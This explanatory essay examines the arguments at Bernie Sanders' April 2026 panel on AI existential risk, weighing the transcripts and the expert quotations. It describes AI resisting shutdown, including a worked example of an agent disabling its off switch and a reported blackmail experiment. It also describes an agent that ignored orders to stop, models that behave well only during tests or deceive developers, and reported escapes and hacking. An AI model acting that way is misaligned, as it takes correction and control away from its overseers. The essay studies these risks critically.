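# The arguments at Bernie Sanders' April 2026 panel on AI existential risk

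## The event, the speakers and the terms they used

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, held a public discussion at the US Capitol on whether artificial intelligence threatens human survival. Four academics answered his questions: Max Tegmark and David Krueger in person, and Zeng Yi and Xue Lan by video from China. Between them they argued that people could lose control of AI, that governments had not responded urgently enough, and that the United States and China should cooperate on safety.

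The worry is about AI more capable than any that existed at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind aim to build systems that match or outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Some of the field's best-known researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn that nobody yet knows how to control such systems. Policymakers in Washington also feared that China would build them first. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that both parties mostly treated AI as a race between the two countries. Sanders broke with that view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others attacked him for inviting scientists from China, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

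### A public discussion, not a hearing

Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported that the discussion lasted about 75 minutes and was broadcast live from the Capitol. It was 7 a.m. on Thursday 30 April for Zeng and Xue, so Chinese accounts date the event a day later. Most of the audience were congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

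The event appears to have had no formal committee status. The schedule of committee meetings for 29 April, which congress.wiki (2026) copies from the Congressional Record, does not list the discussion. It also lists no meeting of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), the only committee anyone has linked to the event. The floor record on congress.wiki lists nine panels that had permission to meet during that day's session, and HELP is not among them.

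The event's absence from two lists is indirect evidence that it was not a committee hearing, but other evidence supports this. In a speech on GovInfo, Sanders described himself as the ranking member of HELP, meaning the senior member on the minority side. A committee's chair calls its hearings. In his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, from 11 May, Sanders said that he had "convened" the scientists and mentioned no committee. Krueger, in his post *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders*, called the event "a public appearance".

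Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), an AI-written summary, presents the event as a committee hearing in which members press the witnesses. In the full transcript, Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Sanders asks all the questions and no other senator speaks. This affects how much weight to give the discussion, because in a committee hearing the other side usually gets to call witnesses too. Here Sanders chose the speakers, and none of them argued that the danger was small.

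### The four speakers

Max Tegmark is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who does AI research. He founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Sanders introduced him as the organizer of the 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI development. Tegmark said he had been raising the alarm since at least 2014. His research group at MIT had worked for years on interpretability, the study of how an AI system's internal workings produce its behaviour. He told the audience that he had decided to leave that field.

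David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, had worked in AI for about a dozen years. Sanders credited him with initiating the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Krueger had recently founded a nonprofit called Evitable, a name he chose to counter the claim that nobody can stop the race to more powerful AI. Sanders' office used the phrase "American and Chinese scientists", which is imprecise because Krueger's university is in Canada.

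Zeng Yi is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a member of China's National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee. Sanders introduced him as a member of the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Board on AI. Zeng told the audience he had briefed the UN Security Council three years earlier, at its first meeting on AI.

Xue Lan chairs the Chinese committee on which Zeng sits. He is dean of both Schwarzman College and the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Sanders also introduced him as a senior fellow at Brookings, a Washington think tank. He studies science and technology policy, though headlines called him a computer scientist. According to Xue, the committee drew up a set of governance principles that came before China's later AI rules. He therefore knows Chinese regulation firsthand, and his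 assessments of it partly concern his own work.

### Five terms

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. If someone asks about a trip to Rome, a chatbot suggests flights, while an agent compares fares, books and pays for a seat, and adds the dates to the calendar. Krueger thought an audience first needs to understand that people who fear losing control of AI have agents in mind, not chatbots.

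Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reduce the number of open customer complaints, and the agent closes them all without answering them. The agent has followed the instruction, but the company wanted satisfied customers. Krueger said that his field has largely settled on alignment as the way to control autonomous systems, and that nobody knows how to achieve it reliably.

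Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. As a low-stakes example, Krueger described a researcher at Meta who asked an AI to clean up an inbox. The AI began deleting the emails and carried on while the researcher repeatedly wrote to it to stop. The speakers feared that a far more powerful system would behave this way and that nobody could switch it off afterwards.

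Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially every intellectual task. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they can do nothing else. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in physics, business, persuasion and programming. Tegmark defined it as AI that outperforms people "by huge margins at every job". Sanders' definition, in the statement his office released in May, adds that the artificial mind must be able to operate "independently beyond our control". This matters for the treaty he proposes, because a ban is easy to justify if superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition. Under Tegmark's definition, supporters of a ban still have to show that such a capable system would escape control, and the speakers devoted much of their argument to this.

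None of the speakers defined existential risk. The term usually means a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's future. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, since the survivors could rebuild. The speakers did not keep to one meaning. Krueger spoke of extinction "or something equivalently bad", which fits the usual definition. Tegmark spoke of ending "civilization as we know it", which people might survive and recover from. The percentages they gave for these outcomes are therefore not strictly comparable.

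### The three statements behind the discussion

Sanders drew much of the material for his opening speech from two public statements made in 2023. The Future of Life Institute published the first, an open letter, in March of that year. More than a thousand people signed it by Sanders' count, including Elon Musk. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Its questions range from propaganda and the automation of jobs to the "loss of control of our civilization".

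The Center for AI Safety published the second statement in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Those three signatures make the statement useful to Sanders, because the people building the technology cannot easily dismiss a warning they signed. But the statement proposes no measures, and all three continued building AI after signing it. It is good evidence that informed people take the risk seriously, but it is not evidence that they support a pause.

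Only Zeng brought up the third text, a statement the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement is narrower than the March 2023 letter because it would not restrict other AI research, and stricter because the prohibition would end only when those conditions are met, not on a set date. Zeng repeated his earlier reason for supporting it, which was that there is still no scientific evidence that a superintelligence can be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so.

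Nobody listed which of the four had signed each text. Sanders said that Tegmark organized the letter and that Krueger initiated the extinction statement. Zeng named Tegmark, Xue and himself together in connection with the superintelligence statement. The discussion does not show whether Xue, for example, signed either 2023 statement.

### The record of what they said

Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, has the most readable full transcript, though its editors tidied the speech and made occasional mistakes, such as calling 30 April a Friday. The video is on Sanders' YouTube account, and a copy of its automatic captions circulates under the video's title, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*. The captions are full of errors (the logician Gödel becomes "God"), but they include words that the editors cut. For example, they show that when Sanders read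 out the 2023 letter, he added "and most importantly" before its question about nonhuman minds that might replace us. A shorter clip on Dailymotion contains only the opening speech, and its captions omit his complaint that countries have made no treaty on AI.

*Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Xue's own institute, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, also gives a text of his answers. Its wording differs from the transcript's, sometimes in ways that change the meaning. The most important difference concerns punishment. In the transcript, Xue says that governments should avoid heavy punishment "when it may not work", which would mean giving up on penalties where they are ineffective. The Tsinghua text has "when nudge may work", which means trying gentle pressure first wherever that might be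 enough. The automatic captions read "when not may work", which is close to nonsense, but "not" is an easy mishearing of "nudge". Tsinghua's version also fits better with the rest of his answer, about officials and companies working together, so it is probably what he said.

Elsewhere the transcript and captions are more reliable than the Tsinghua text. In both, Xue calls AI a change that people must learn to "cope with", where the Tsinghua text has "embrace". The Tsinghua text also includes a question in which Sanders quotes an earlier lecture where Xue called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room". In the transcript and captions, Sanders instead asks a general question about the lessons of history, Zeng answers first, and Xue then asks to add something. The Tsinghua text also omits an exchange about protecting children online. It looks more like a lightly revised script from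 before the event than a record of it.

Summaries need the same caution. The institute's news report, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), credits Xue with proposing mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk, but he mentions neither in the transcript. Broadband Breakfast credits Sanders with citing a poll that Tegmark cited. It also says Xue briefed the UN Security Council, though Zeng was the one who spoke of having done so.

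### Where the four agreed and where they differed

All four panelists held that present efforts to govern AI fall short of its risks, and that rival countries should work together on safety. Published accounts report more agreement than this. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four thought warnings such as Hinton's, of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, were not overstated. But Sanders asked only Tegmark, Zeng and Krueger about those warnings. He asked Xue whether countries had come together effectively to meet the threat. Xue talked about guardrails and how uncertain the risks are, and he never said that evening that AI could end humanity.

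The main differences were these:

- Krueger considered human extinction the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Zeng openly disagreed with so dark a picture and thought that a superintelligence could turn out deeply altruistic, provided that people first learn to treat other species better.
- For Tegmark and Krueger the gravest danger lies in systems that do not exist yet. Zeng said that today's AI could already bring catastrophe, because people credit it with an understanding it does not have.
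- Krueger wanted to halt the race to superintelligence. Tegmark's first step was to make AI companies meet safety standards before they sell a product, as drug and car makers must. Xue preferred quick, imperfect rules that officials revise as they learn.
- Krueger said that government had done "essentially nothing" in three years of warnings. Xue described many international efforts, too fragmented to be effective, and a Chinese system of regulation that works despite its weaknesses.
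- Xue rejected the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race at all. Tegmark and Krueger took the race to be real and denied that it was inevitable.

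## What Sanders meant by "a runaway train with no brakes"

In his opening speech, Sanders said that the richest and most powerful people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". His argument went roughly like this:

1. AI may become smarter than people, as many scientists expect.
2. Its builders admit that they do not understand how it works or know where it is heading.
3. Nothing is stopping them. There has been no pause, no treaty and, he said, no serious discussion in the Senate.
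4. People could therefore lose control of AI, with catastrophic consequences.
5. Countries should therefore cooperate to prevent this, as they did on nuclear weapons.

Before this, Sanders listed more immediate harms: tens of millions of lost jobs, young people who depend on chatbots for emotional support, mass surveillance, and voters who cannot tell truth from lies. These had been his main subject in February, when he told a Stanford audience that he wanted a moratorium on new AI data centres, as Gambino reported in *'Slow this thing down'*. These harms do little to support the argument about losing control, because a technology can destroy jobs while its owners remain in full control of it.

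The weakest step in Sanders' argument is from not understanding AI to losing control of it. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, and did not lose control of them. The argument also needs a reason to think that a very capable system would pursue something its makers did not want and resist correction. Sanders did not give one in his speech, but left that to Tegmark and Krueger.

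### The claims in the image

The train image combines three claims: AI development is accelerating, nobody is steering it, and nobody has the means to stop it.

Sanders offered mainly spending figures and a prediction as evidence that AI is accelerating. But heavy spending can still produce slow progress. He had given better evidence in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), his Senate speech of 25 February. In it he cited a finding by Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a group that tests AI systems, that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, AI that can handle one-hour tasks today will handle four-hour tasks in 14 months.

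AI progress is fast, but companies choose to keep paying for it, so "runaway" would fit better if AI began to speed up its own development. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, said AI researchers and chief executives widely believe that using AI to do AI research could start a "runaway feedback loop". Companies increasingly use their own models to automate their work, but they decide how much to tell the government about it.

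The claim about steering is partly right. The *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), for an earlier Senate hearing, quotes a 2023 paper by the researcher Samuel Bowman, who wrote that there were "no reliable techniques for steering the behavior of LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). In 2026 Toner added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish documents describing severe risks from their own systems, including that AI might evade human control entirely. But the companies do know where they are trying to go, since they have announced that they want to build superintelligence, though they cannot predict what happens if they succeed.

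Sanders based the "no brakes" part of the comparison on the years since 2023, when the open letter asked for a six-month pause. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter, later told a TED audience that "nobody paused" (*Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, 2025). The lack of a pause does not show that pausing was impossible.

Several companies are competing to develop AI, so it would be more accurate to picture several trains racing each other, each with a driver who is afraid to brake first. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, counted five major American companies working on the most advanced models, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Any of them could stop, but they have strong reasons not to. Toner described in 2024 how they need to beat their competitors to market and keep raising money, so that at some companies the launch date determines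 how much safety work gets done. A company that stops alone bears all the losses while the others carry on.

Sanders' call for international cooperation makes sense only if AI development has brakes or somebody can still build them. Otherwise, an international agreement could not stop it.

### The figures

Sanders said that four AI companies would spend almost $700 billion on data centres in 2026, which he equated to the cost of the Manhattan Project every three weeks. The comparison is about right. $700 billion a year is about $40 billion every three weeks, and the Manhattan Project cost roughly $2 billion in the 1940s, or $30 billion to $40 billion in today's dollars, depending on the inflation adjustment.

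The comparison is less dramatic as a share of the economy. The Manhattan Project cost a little under 1% of one year's US economic output at the time, while $700 billion is a little over 2% of output now. By that measure, the companies spend a Manhattan Project about every five months. Sanders accounted for this in his February speech by comparing $670 billion of spending with the Moon landing as a percentage of GDP. Spending on this scale is good evidence of how committed the companies are, but data centres also run today's products, so not all of the money goes towards more powerful AI.

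His other calculation is wrong. Sanders cited Hassabis, who predicts a transformation ten times as big as the industrial revolution and ten times as fast, and concluded that it could have 100 times the impact. Suppose the industrial revolution took 100 years. Hassabis' prediction would then mean ten times as much change in ten years. The change per year would be 100 times greater, but the total impact would be only ten times greater. Sanders had made the same mistake in February. The claim about change per year arguably suits his case better, because his complaint is that society has too little time to adapt.

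### Where the quotations come from

Sanders quoted five people in quick succession on the danger. Most of the quotations fairly represent the views of the people quoted, but some leave out important context.

Sanders quoted **Helen Toner** almost word for word as saying that AI companies are "deadly serious" about building machines that outperform humans at everything, and that the companies do not know whether they can control these machines. She said this on 22 April at a Senate hearing on Chinese theft of intellectual property, repeating an answer from a hearing the year before, according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026). She also said she doubted some of the companies' timelines but thought they could very possibly reach their goals within ten years. She wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. In her written testimony, she recommended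 that companies disclose more about their work and did not propose a pause.

**Yoshua Bengio.** Sanders quoted Bengio as warning, in a single sentence, that we are "playing with fire" and that nobody yet knows how to keep the machines from turning on us. The sentence appears to join two remarks. Sanders printed them as separate quotations, with "the machines" in brackets, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an opinion article for The Wall Street Journal. The second remark matches Bengio's TED talk of April 2025, where "they" referred to the smarter-than-human machines that companies want to build. Bengio made the same point about "powerful AIs" in another talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. So he was talking mainly about future systems, which a listener could easily miss in Sanders' version.

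The 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity is Geoffrey Hinton's personal judgement, not based on any experiment or calculation. Krueger told the audience that Hinton's own estimate is closer to 50%, and that he lowers it out of respect for other experts' views. In 2024 Toner quoted a vaguer estimate from Hinton, that humanity had "a better than even chance" of surviving. Sanders also gave no number in his February speech, reporting only that Hinton had told him there was "a real chance" of losing control.

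Sanders quoted **Andrew Yao**, a Chinese computer scientist who won the Turing Award, as warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Yao also signed a 2025 statement in Shanghai, with Hinton and Bengio, that cited evidence that existing systems deceive their developers and warned that smarter systems might escape human control, as Gu reported in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (2025). He helped to start the series of scientific meetings that produced the statement, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). But he is more hopeful than the quotation suggests. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reported his view that people can enjoy a better life if governments manage AI's safety well.

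The quotation from **David Sacks** is the least useful of the five, because it shows little more than that he once entertained the worry. Sanders called him a top White House AI adviser and quoted a since-deleted tweet in which Sacks described human-level AI as "a potential successor species". Sacks had left that job on 26 March, a month before the panel, though he still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of him. He had also said in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", Axios reported.

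### How much the testimony can prove

The best-supported part of Sanders' argument is that AI developers cannot fully explain or reliably control their systems. Developers say this themselves from first-hand knowledge, and it would be an odd thing to invent about a product they are trying to sell.

Their predictions deserve more suspicion. A company may attract investors by saying it will soon build superintelligence, and a Carnegie Endowment (2023) commentary warned that the media and investment environment rewards hype. Toner disagreed with people who dismiss such talk as marketing. From what she had seen inside the industry, many of the scientists and engineers sincerely expect to build human-level AI within 20 years, some of them much sooner. Their sincerity is a reason to believe they will try, but it is weaker evidence that they will succeed, since sincere people are often wrong about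 deadlines.

The experts also disagree with one another. Sanders introduced Bengio as the world's most cited living scientist. But Yann LeCun, who is also among the most cited and often collaborates with Bengio, considers talk of existential risk ridiculous, according to The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*. Not everyone who signed the 2023 extinction statement believed that AI could cause extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had understood the statement to mean that AI deserves serious attention, as pandemics and nuclear war do.

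Others accept that the risk is real but reject Sanders' sense of emergency. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argues that AI developers must eventually deal with the existential threat, but that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems. Amodei describes the dangers at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* but also warns against "doomerism".

Sanders quoted nobody with such views. His witnesses can establish that losing control of AI is a serious possibility, but not how likely it is. The possibility is all he needs to justify talks between governments. As Toner told the Senate in 2024, experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect, and there is no good neutral method for deciding who is right.

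### The companies' promises to pause

If AI companies have brakes, the obvious place to look for them is in their own promises to stop. Sanders quoted three in a letter of 10 August 2026 to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta:

- In 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures.
- In 2025, Meta said that it would stop developing an AI that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not mitigate the risk.
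- Also in 2025, OpenAI said that it would "halt further development" of AI with "critical" capabilities until strong safeguards were in place.

Sanders wrote after all three companies had reported that their models had escaped their control. OpenAI's model had hacked into another company's computers. Sanders declared that AI had now reached a critical threshold and told the companies to keep their word. He relied on the head of the CIA, who had called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", and did not compare the incidents with the companies' own definitions of the threshold. Each company defines its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has reached it, so the companies could reply that the conditions for a pause had not been met, and no outsider had the authority to overrule them.

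They can also change the promises. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, two months before the panel. Critics cited this decision in a statement that The Next Web covered in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). When Sanders wrote to Amodei in August, he quoted a commitment that Anthropic had abandoned six months earlier. Toner told the Senate in 2024 that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

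Outside restraints on the companies were not much stronger. By August the White House had a framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release, but it was voluntary, and five Democratic senators complained that its standards were opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Altman had told an earlier Senate hearing that compulsory approval before release would be "disastrous", according to a commentary quoted in Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Sanders ended his August letter with a threat that senators would act if the companies did not, and in September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

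One of the companies, Anthropic, later slowed down. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

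This disproves "no brakes" if taken literally, but the delay may achieve very little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors can keep training. If the estimate is roughly right, a single company can pause its own training without slowing overall AI development much, which gives Sanders a better argument for joint limits than the one he made in April.

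## Tegmark and Krueger on how people could lose control of AI

Sanders left it to Krueger and Tegmark to explain why people might be unable to correct a very capable AI or switch it off. They did so in pieces, over several answers in the transcript that Pekingnology published. Put together, their argument is:

1. Companies are building AI agents that can do everything people can do, with little or no supervision.
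2. People can control such an agent only if it is aligned.
3. Nobody can reliably align an agent, or reliably detect that they have failed.
4. A capable agent with a misaligned goal, one that differs from what its makers intended, has a reason to resist shutdown.
5. A superintelligent agent could resist successfully.

If all five claims are true, anyone who builds a superintelligence with current methods is likely to lose control of it. The claims about what companies are building and how little they understand it are well supported. Philosophers have mostly focused their criticism on the claim about shutdown.

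### Agents and their goals

Krueger started with agents because a chatbot that only answers questions has few ways to act on a bad goal. A month before the panel, Krueger (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Rogue AI is already here* that an agent could do anything a person can do on a computer.

Companies have an obvious reason to build agents, which can replace paid labour and so could be enormously valuable. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes how a language model becomes an agent. A user states an objective, the model writes a plan, and software carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model.

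When nobody checks each step, a lot depends on the agent having the right goal. The goal can be wrong in at least two ways, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives examples of both. Developers may reward the wrong thing. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. An agent may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

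These simple agents acted in simulated worlds and could not hurt anyone. Krueger worried that developers of a powerful agent "might get very close to getting the goal right" and still fail. David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the wider argument, replies that slight misalignment need not lead to catastrophe. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, he says, but that is no reason to expect it to overthrow humanity.

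### Programmed systems and "grown" ones

Tegmark explained why developers cannot look inside an AI and check its goal. Engineers programmed the intelligence into the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. They wrote rules for scoring a position, such as how exposed the king was, so they could trace a strange move back to the rule that caused it. Developers "grow" today's most powerful systems instead. They start with a fairly simple design and feed it huge amounts of data and computing power, and a training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. Engineers don't choose those numbers or write the goal into the code. Tegmark was giving up interpretability research because of this difficulty.

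Krueger wrote in Fortune that current tests can show that an AI is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. A test covers only the situations the testers thought of, and an agent with a bad goal might behave well during tests because revealing the goal would make it harder to achieve.

Krueger went further in that article, saying we should not expect any amount of investment to solve either problem in the foreseeable future. A decade of failure is weak evidence for such a strong claim. The claim is also in tension with his remark on the panel that "we need more time to figure out what we're doing", since more time helps only if the problems are solvable.

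The contrast between programmed and grown systems also helps the critics. In the classic stories about AI disasters, a machine follows a crude instruction literally. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer cures. A system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing can recognise that nobody wants this. When Thorstad put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already old by 2026, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a grown system can understand what people want, but not that it would act on that understanding when it had a task to finish and nobody was watching.

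### Why an agent might resist shutdown

Tegmark argued that turning the AI off may not be a reliable answer to these worries. He cited a prediction by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that a smart enough AI, given any goal, will try to avoid a premature shutdown because it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. Tegmark added that an AI in a recent experiment had resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown.

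The prediction comes from Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008). A "drive" here is a tendency that many different goals produce, and it has nothing to do with emotions or fear of death.

Suppose a company gives an agent one task, sorting 10,000 old records, and the agent cares only about finishing it. Finishing is worth 1 to the agent and failing is worth 0. If it keeps running, it has a 90% chance of finishing. There is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off before it gets anywhere. The agent can leave the off switch alone or disable it:

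- If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of finishing is 63% (0.7 × 0.9).
- If it disables the switch, its chance is 90%.

So the AI disables the switch because staying on is useful for sorting records, as it would be for almost any other task. It does this even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

This conclusion depends on the agent foreseeing the shutdown and knowing how to prevent it. The agent must also choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The task must be the only thing it gives weight to, so that it ignores everything else, including what the people who can shut it down want.

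Omohundro argued in a 2008 talk (*AGI-08 Talk*, published in 2009) that advanced AI would maximise expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles and waste money. Inconsistent preferences waste resources and let rivals exploit whoever has them, so a system that can improve itself has a reason to get rid of them. Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation in his own proofs but says he is sceptical of this kind of argument for it.

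Tegmark's "any goal" is also stronger than what Omohundro claimed. Omohundro's 2008 paper says that the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a chess robot that stops people from unplugging it. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) explains that the robot might even kill, because a goal of winning at chess gives no negative weight to murder. He proposes giving such systems cooperative goals as well, and backing these up with laws. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that he had seen "no evidence that it's extremely hard" to create goals aligned with human values. Krueger is much more pessimistic than Omohundro, who came up with the shutdown argument.

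But Omohundro also warned that simple fixes tend to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form. Suppose the company trains the record-sorting agent to treat tampering with the switch as a penalty of 0.5. Disabling the switch is now worth 0.4 (0.9 − 0.5), less than the 0.63 from leaving it alone, so the agent leaves it alone. If the agent then learns that someone is definitely about to switch it off, leaving the switch alone is worth 0 and disabling it is still worth 0.4, so the agent disables it.

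### The objections

An early objection was that programs know nothing about the world outside their task. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, argues that a chess program's calculations have no meaning beyond the chess problem that people defined for it. This is right about ordinary chess programs, which have no concept of a plug, but it is much less convincing for an agent that reads a company's email and runs commands on the company's computers.

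The main published objection is that an agent may care about more than one thing. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies this to an agent that someone has asked to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could do serious harm, so an agent that cares about harm should now expect worse results from continuing. An agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason to stop because they asked. Thorstad compares this to his dog, who will eat something disgusting from the street but drops it when told to.

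The objection also applies to a mathematical version of the shutdown argument. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably stop people from pressing its off button. One assumption is that the agent cares about what happens after it tampers with the button but not about the tampering itself. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's requests would care about the tampering.

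This is a good answer to Tegmark's claim about any goal, but a weaker one to Krueger, who was talking about agents that developers had failed to align. Thorstad's agent obeys because it cares what people want, and Krueger objects that nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will care. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect alignment and still care enough to stop when people warn it of a catastrophe. He and Krueger therefore disagree mostly about how badly alignment is likely to fail.

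Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, a trained agent that faces shutdown in a new situation will probably avoid it. According to Thorstad, the proof assumes that all goals that fit the training equally well are equally likely. He thinks this is unrealistic. Someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one. Today's models also carry lessons over to new cases, though not perfectly.

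Dmitri Gallow raises a different objection in *Instrumental Divergence*, that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him, but he is not going to spend his life trying to become one. An AI that must deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it stopped to gather resources first. Gallow also finds that a superintelligence with random desires would have no better than even odds of choosing to protect its own survival. It would, however, tend to protect its desires from change, which would make it harder to correct.

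The result about survival is less reassuring than it sounds, because companies do not choose goals at random. They train agents to finish tasks, which an agent cannot do while it is turned off.

Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that most goals make power useful, but thinks it often fails to predict what an agent will do, because which option gives more power can depend on the agent's goals. The prediction works better for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it likes best. The argument is therefore most reliable for the kind of system that worried Tegmark and Krueger.

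### Zoo animals and extinct species

An AI's resistance to shutdown is a disaster only if it succeeds. The Meta researcher whose agent was deleting her emails eventually stopped it by what Krueger called "the digital equivalent of pulling the plug". He and Tegmark said little about how a superintelligence would prevent this. Omohundro's writings suggest that it could copy itself onto many machines, so that no single switch would turn it off.

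On the panel, Tegmark and Krueger relied mainly on comparisons with other species. Tegmark told the audience to visit the Washington Zoo and ask whether the smartest species was the one in the cages. Krueger told them to think of the species that humans had driven extinct, often because people needed the habitat for some project.

The comparison shows that a more capable species can dominate others, and that the others may be unable to resist. Krueger's version also shows that the dominant species need not hate the others, since people rarely destroy a forest because they dislike the beetles in it.

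Tegmark's zoo comparison does not show that an AI would want to dominate anyone. Humans evolved under pressure to survive and compete for food and land, while an AI gets its goals from training. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If so, intelligence alone would make an AI neither kind nor greedy. To conclude that AI would cause a catastrophe, Tegmark still needs Omohundro's argument or something like it.

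The comparison is also flawed because people can, at least for now, design AI, test it and decide whether to build it, whereas beetles had no such control over humans.

Even an AI that wanted power might not destroy everyone else to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power but do not destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other countries. But states also hold back because their rivals can hurt them. If people could no more hurt a superintelligence than beetles can hurt a construction company, their safety would depend almost entirely on whether it cared about them. Zeng was more hopeful than Krueger that a superintelligence could care about people.

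### Losing influence without a takeover

Krueger also said he expected that if superintelligence arrived, people would struggle to keep any relevance in society, then to have power over the future, and finally to get the basic resources they need to survive. This could happen even without an AI that resists shutdown.

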